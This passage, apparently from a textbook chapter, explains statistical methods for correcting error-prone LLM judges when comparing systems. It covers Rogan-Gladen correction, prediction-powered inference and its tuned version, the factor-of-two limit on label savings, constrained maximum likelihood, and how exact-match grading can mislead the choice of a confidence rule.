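The travel company in the previous section used 400 pairs of chatbot answers to measure its judge's error rates, and found a false-positive rate of 25% and a false-negative rate of 15%. Suppose that a month later the judge picks the new chatbot on 58% of 10,000 fresh questions. The corrected win rate is (0.58 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25 − 0.15) = 55%, with a 95% interval of about 48–62%, so the new chatbot may not be ahead. Without the correction, the interval would be 57–59%, which looks like a clear lead.

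### Why each system needs its own error rates

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this kind of correction for language-model judges and offers guarantees for when the outputs change. Fiedler (2026) points out in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that the guarantees hold only if a judge's verdict depends only on whether the answer is correct. If that were true, a developer could measure the judge's error rates once and reuse them for every system, which would save a lot of labelling.

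When two systems share the same assumed error rates, the false-positive rate cancels and

estimated difference = observed difference / J.

Correcting both systems' scores with the same error rates can't change which system is ahead, as long as J is positive, but it always widens the gap. If the developer applies A's error rates to both systems, B's corrected score is 66% instead of 55%, and its false lead grows from 5 points to 6.

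Fiedler tested this on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Two judges read the reasoning of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, without the final answers, and decided whether it led to the correct answer. In biology, Gemma was actually 4.8 points ahead of Qwen. The judge Mistral Large accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's, so Gemma was 12.7 points behind in the raw scores. When both systems were corrected with the judge's error rates on Qwen, Gemma was 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points behind. Using separate error rates for each system avoided this confident mistake, but J for Gemma was only 0.09, and the interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead.

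Fiedler recommends measuring J for each system and reporting the difference, but warns that a small difference does not by itself justify a shared correction. In mathematics, the difference in J was not statistically significant, yet the shared correction gave Qwen a significant lead of 8.9 points even though the two systems were practically level.

A shared correction can create a false gap between two systems even when the grader has the same J on both. Suppose its false-positive and false-negative rates are 10% and 20% on one system, and 20% and 10% on the other, so J is 0.70 for both. If both systems are right 60% of the time, the grader accepts 52% of the first system's answers and 62% of the second's, and the shared correction widens this difference to 14 points. Developers should therefore compare false-positive and false-negative rates separately.

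### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects the average score without estimating error rates. People label a random sample of n outputs from the system, and the grader scores both these and a much larger set of N unlabelled outputs. The estimate is

average grader score on the N outputs + average of (human label − grader score) on the n outputs.

Suppose the grader accepts 58% of 10,000 of A's answers. On another 200 answers, people accept 63% and the grader accepts 61%. The grader seems to be 2 points too strict, so the estimate is 60%. The method is unbiased whatever mistakes the grader makes, because the average grader score enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Its variance is

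Var(grader score)/N + Var(human label − grader score)/n.

If the grader makes many mistakes, the second term can exceed the variance of the human labels alone, and the developer would do better to ignore the grader. A tuned version, often called PPI++, avoids this by giving the grader a weight λ:

estimate = average human label + λ × (average grader score on the N outputs − average grader score on the n outputs).

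In the example, the grader accepted more of the labelled sample than of the other answers, which suggests that the sample was slightly better than average. The weight determines how far to lower the human figure of 63%. With λ = 1 the estimate is 60%, as in the untuned version, and with λ = 0 the grader has no effect. The best weight is the covariance of human label and grader score, divided by (1 + n/N) times the variance of the grader score. For A it is 0.77, which gives 60.7%. If ρ is the correlation between human labels and grader scores, the variance at the best weight is

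(θ(1 − θ)/n) × (1 − ρ²/(1 + n/N)).

With unlimited grader scores, the variance of the corrected estimate is (1 − ρ²) times the variance from human labels alone, where ρ is the correlation between grader scores and human labels. At a correlation of 0.7 the factor is 0.51, so 200 human labels give the same precision as about 392 without the grader. At a correlation of 0.5, they give the same precision as only about 267.

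The table applies these formulas to A and B, with 200 human labels and 10,000 grader scores for each system. It treats errors in the two estimates as independent.

| Method | Standard error for A | Standard error for B | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 3.5 points | 3.5 points | 4.9 points |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | 2.7 | 4.5 | 5.3 |
| PPI | 2.3 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
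| Tuned PPI | 2.1 | 2.8 | 3.5 |

For B, the Rogan-Gladen correction is less precise than using the human labels alone. It uses the labels to estimate the grader's error rates but ignores their most direct evidence, the share of outputs that people accepted. None of the methods can reliably detect the 5-point gap with 200 labels per system. For the gap to reach two standard errors, tuned PPI would need about 400 labels per system, and an estimate from human labels alone would need about 780. If both systems answer the same questions, a paired analysis can reduce these numbers.

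Chen and colleagues prove that this order holds generally for yes-or-no verdicts and large samples. Tuned PPI is as precise as maximum likelihood, which estimates the true rate and both error rates together, and no other standard method is more precise. Untuned PPI comes next and Rogan-Gladen last.

They also tested the methods on Chatbot Arena votes, using two judges and three pairs of models. With human labels for a tenth of the votes, the 90% intervals for the win rate averaged 0.27 to 0.30 wide for the best methods, 0.35 to 0.44 for untuned PPI and 0.76 to 0.96 for Rogan-Gladen. Each sample had only 41 to 49 human labels, yet a textbook interval from those labels alone would be 0.23 to 0.26 wide. The judges therefore seem to have added almost nothing, as their low J (0.14 to 0.46) would suggest.

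In Fiedler's biology test, tuned PPI put the right model ahead but overstated its lead. With labels for the whole calibration set, it estimated the lead at 14.2 points using one judge and 13.3 using the other, and both intervals excluded the true lead of 4.8. Fiedler treats this as a sign of poor judges, but a poor judge should make the method less precise without biasing it. Both estimates relied on the same randomly chosen third of the questions, so Gemma may have done unusually well on that third.

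### Why a weaker judge saves at most half the labels

The formula for tuned PPI limits what a grader can save. Unless the correlation is perfect, even an unlimited number of grader scores multiplies the value of the human labels only by 1/(1 − ρ²). Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can do better, and that this factor is at most two when the judge is no more accurate than the system it evaluates. Their theorem assumes that

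- people label a random sample of the outputs,
- the method is unbiased whatever the judge's error rates, so it has to learn about them from those labels,
- it uses only verdicts and labels, not the content of the outputs, and
- the judge agrees with the human labels on at least half of the outputs, but no more often than the evaluated system is right.

Suppose a system gives 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and a judge makes 100 mistakes in grading them. In the best case, the judge rejects all 100 wrong answers and 100 of the right ones, so only half of the rejected answers are wrong. Because the judge makes as many mistakes as the system, its verdicts cannot replace most of the human labels.

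The first part of the proof uses the Cramér-Rao bound, a standard lower limit on the variance of unbiased estimates. For this problem, the limit equals the variance of tuned PPI. The second part shows that ρ² is at most one half. A short version replaces each verdict with r, the probability that an output with that verdict is good, and treats r as a forecast. The forecast's expected squared error is r(1 − r). The probability it gives to the wrong label is on average 2r(1 − r), exactly twice as much. If e is the average of this second quantity over all outputs, and b is the share of the system's outputs that are good, then

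ρ² = 1 − e/(2b(1 − b)).

The judge makes at least as many mistakes as the system, whose error rate is 1 − b. Dorner and colleagues show that e must then also be at least 1 − b. Substituting this gives

ρ² ≤ 1 − 1/(2b), so 1/(1 − ρ²) ≤ 2b.

Since b cannot exceed 1, the factor cannot exceed 2. For a system that is right 80% of the time, the factor is at most 1.6. In the example with 100 mistakes each, it is 1.8.

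The limit is higher for a better judge. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the system, each human label could be worth up to four. The grader in the opening example grades 90% of A's answers correctly, which is far higher than the share A gets right, and the factor for A is 2.7. The limit depends on how accurately the judge grades, so a model that is worse at solving Sudoku puzzles than the system it grades can still raise the limit by checking finished grids accurately.

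Dorner and colleagues' experiments gave smaller savings than the theorem allows. On MMLU, the savings factor stayed below two except when the leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helped somewhat, but the factor stayed below two when Llama 3.1 405B judged a stronger model. Dividing MMLU into its 57 subjects rarely helped. When GPT-4 judged two stronger models, no subject had a factor above two.

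### Setting limits on the error rates

Later papers try to reduce the number of human labels needed by relaxing the theorem's assumptions. Chen and colleagues suggest predicting each human label from the content of the output as well as the verdict. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses knowledge of the judge's error rates.

If a developer knew both error rates exactly, every grader score would add information. Shen and colleagues prove that the variance would then be that of the human labels alone divided by

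1 + (N/n)ρ².

With 50 grader scores per human label and a correlation of 0.7, each label would be worth more than 25 human labels used alone. The factor-of-two limit doesn't apply here because the theorem covers only methods that are unbiased for every possible pair of error rates.

But nobody knows the error rates exactly. If the developer assumes a false-positive rate of 35% for B when the true rate is 30%, the estimate falls from 55% to about 51%, and extra grader scores do not remove this bias. An estimate based on the wrong rate can still be the better choice when labels are scarce. With 50 human labels and 10,000 grader scores, tuned PPI, which does not assume an error rate, has a standard error of 5.5 points for B, more than the 4-point bias. With 200 labels its standard error is 2.8 points, so the developer would do better to use tuned PPI.

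Shen and colleagues therefore propose constrained maximum likelihood, which restricts each error rate to a range instead of fixing it. Within these ranges, the method finds the two error rates and the true rate that make the human labels and grader verdicts most probable. By default, the ranges are 75% credible intervals calculated from the human labels, so they narrow as labels accumulate. If the grader accepts 12 of 40 answers that people marked wrong, for example, the false-positive rate must lie between roughly 23% and 39%.

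On datasets of toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, this method lowered mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with tuned PPI and similar methods, equivalent to having about 10% more human labels. A second version sets separate ranges for groups of outputs on which the judge is more or less confident. It lowered the error by up to about 30%, with the largest gains when there were few labels.

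These gains are modest because the default ranges come from the same human labels as the rest of the estimate. Without outside information, the method mainly reduces variance while adding a little bias. A 75% interval misses the true value about a quarter of the time, so at least one of the two ranges will be wrong in roughly 44% of evaluations. The proofs cover fixed error rates rather than ranges, so the evidence for the full method is experimental. Reliable outside evidence, such as a large earlier audit of the same judge on similar outputs, could help more, but the developer would have to trust that the error rates had not changed.

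### Errors that all point one way

Grading errors can also reverse decisions that do not compare two systems. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) studies how developers choose a confidence rule, which assigns each answer a probability of being correct. A rule can use the model's stated confidence directly or adjust it using answers already marked right or wrong. Developers usually keep the rule with the lowest Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the probability and the label (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one).

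The grader was exact match, a program that accepts an answer only if its wording matches a reference. On 141 test answers, the rules chosen with exact-match labels looked 0.239 better than the model's stated confidence. With human labels for the same answers and the same probabilities, they were 0.103 worse (95% interval 0.033 to 0.166).

Exact match rejected 48 of the 115 correct answers and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones, so all its errors favoured whichever rule was less confident. On one correct answer, the model's stated confidence was 1.00 and an adjusted rule gave 0.72. Their squared errors should have been 0 and 0.08, but exact match marked the answer wrong, which changed them to 1 and 0.52 and made the adjusted rule look far better when it was worse. In general, an error in a label shifts the comparison by twice the error times the difference between the two probabilities. Label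 errors therefore have no effect on the comparison where both rules give the same probability, but errors in one direction add up where one rule is consistently less confident.

The adjusted rules were also fitted to exact-match labels. The model's accuracy on the test answers was 82%, but exact match measured it as 48%, so rules fitted to such labels would be too cautious. If the developers had accepted only answers with a confidence of at least 0.8, using the chosen rules instead of the stated confidence would have rejected 57 more correct answers per 100 and only 8 more wrong ones.

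Feng and colleagues repeated the study with new questions and got a weaker result. The adjusted rule again scored higher on exact match, by 0.121, but it scored only 0.017 lower on human labels, with an interval that included zero. The pilot is good evidence that such a reversal can happen, but not that it is common.

PPI could correct this choice too, because it works for any average. The developer would use exact-match labels to calculate the difference in squared error between the rules on every answer, then use a human-labelled sample to estimate the bias in that difference and subtract it. Correcting only the model's overall accuracy would not be enough, because the bias depends on which answers exact match mislabels.

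Another option is to improve the grader first. Feng and colleagues built one that accepts answers matching a reference and otherwise checks them against evidence retrieved using only the question. On new data, its scores for correct answers fell short of full marks by an average of 0.08, compared with 0.16 to 0.20 for judges given only the references. It also gave wrong answers slightly higher scores than those judges did. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that, in tests of finding the top items in a ranking, removing a cheap judge's bias was usually better value than paying for a frontier judge, though the frontier judge could find every top item. However, if longer answers really are better, removing a judge's preference for length also removes useful information.

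### Choosing a correction

The methods differ in what a developer has to assume and in what happens when the assumption is wrong.

| Method | Main assumption | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Raw grader scores | The grader's bias is the same for every system | Confidently ranks systems in the wrong order |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared error rates | Both error rates are the same for every system | Magnifies the false difference by 1/J |
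| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | Each system's measured error rates still apply to its new outputs | Gives very wide intervals, or rates below 0% or above 100%, when J is small |
| Tuned PPI | The human-labelled outputs are a random sample of those being evaluated | Saves few labels when the grader is poor; biased if the sample is unrepresentative |
| Constrained maximum likelihood | The true error rates lie within the chosen ranges | Adds a bias that more grader scores do not remove |

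Tuned PPI is usually the safest choice for comparing systems, because developers can ensure that a sample is random but cannot make a grader's error rates equal across systems. The Rogan-Gladen correction is more useful when the share of good outputs has changed since people labelled the sample and there is no time to label a new one. Even then, the new outputs need to contain similar kinds of mistakes to those in the labelled sample. All the corrections move the score towards the human labels, so they cannot fix errors that arise because the human panel applied the wrong standard.

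A developer can sample some outputs more heavily than others, as long as they know each output's chance of selection. To test their grader, Feng and colleagues had people label all 167 answers on which it disagreed with at least one of three other judges, and 233 chosen at random from the remaining 831. They then gave each of those 233 about 3.6 times the weight of a disputed answer. Without the weights, the disputed answers would have counted for 42% of the sample instead of 17%, which would have distorted every grader's error rates.
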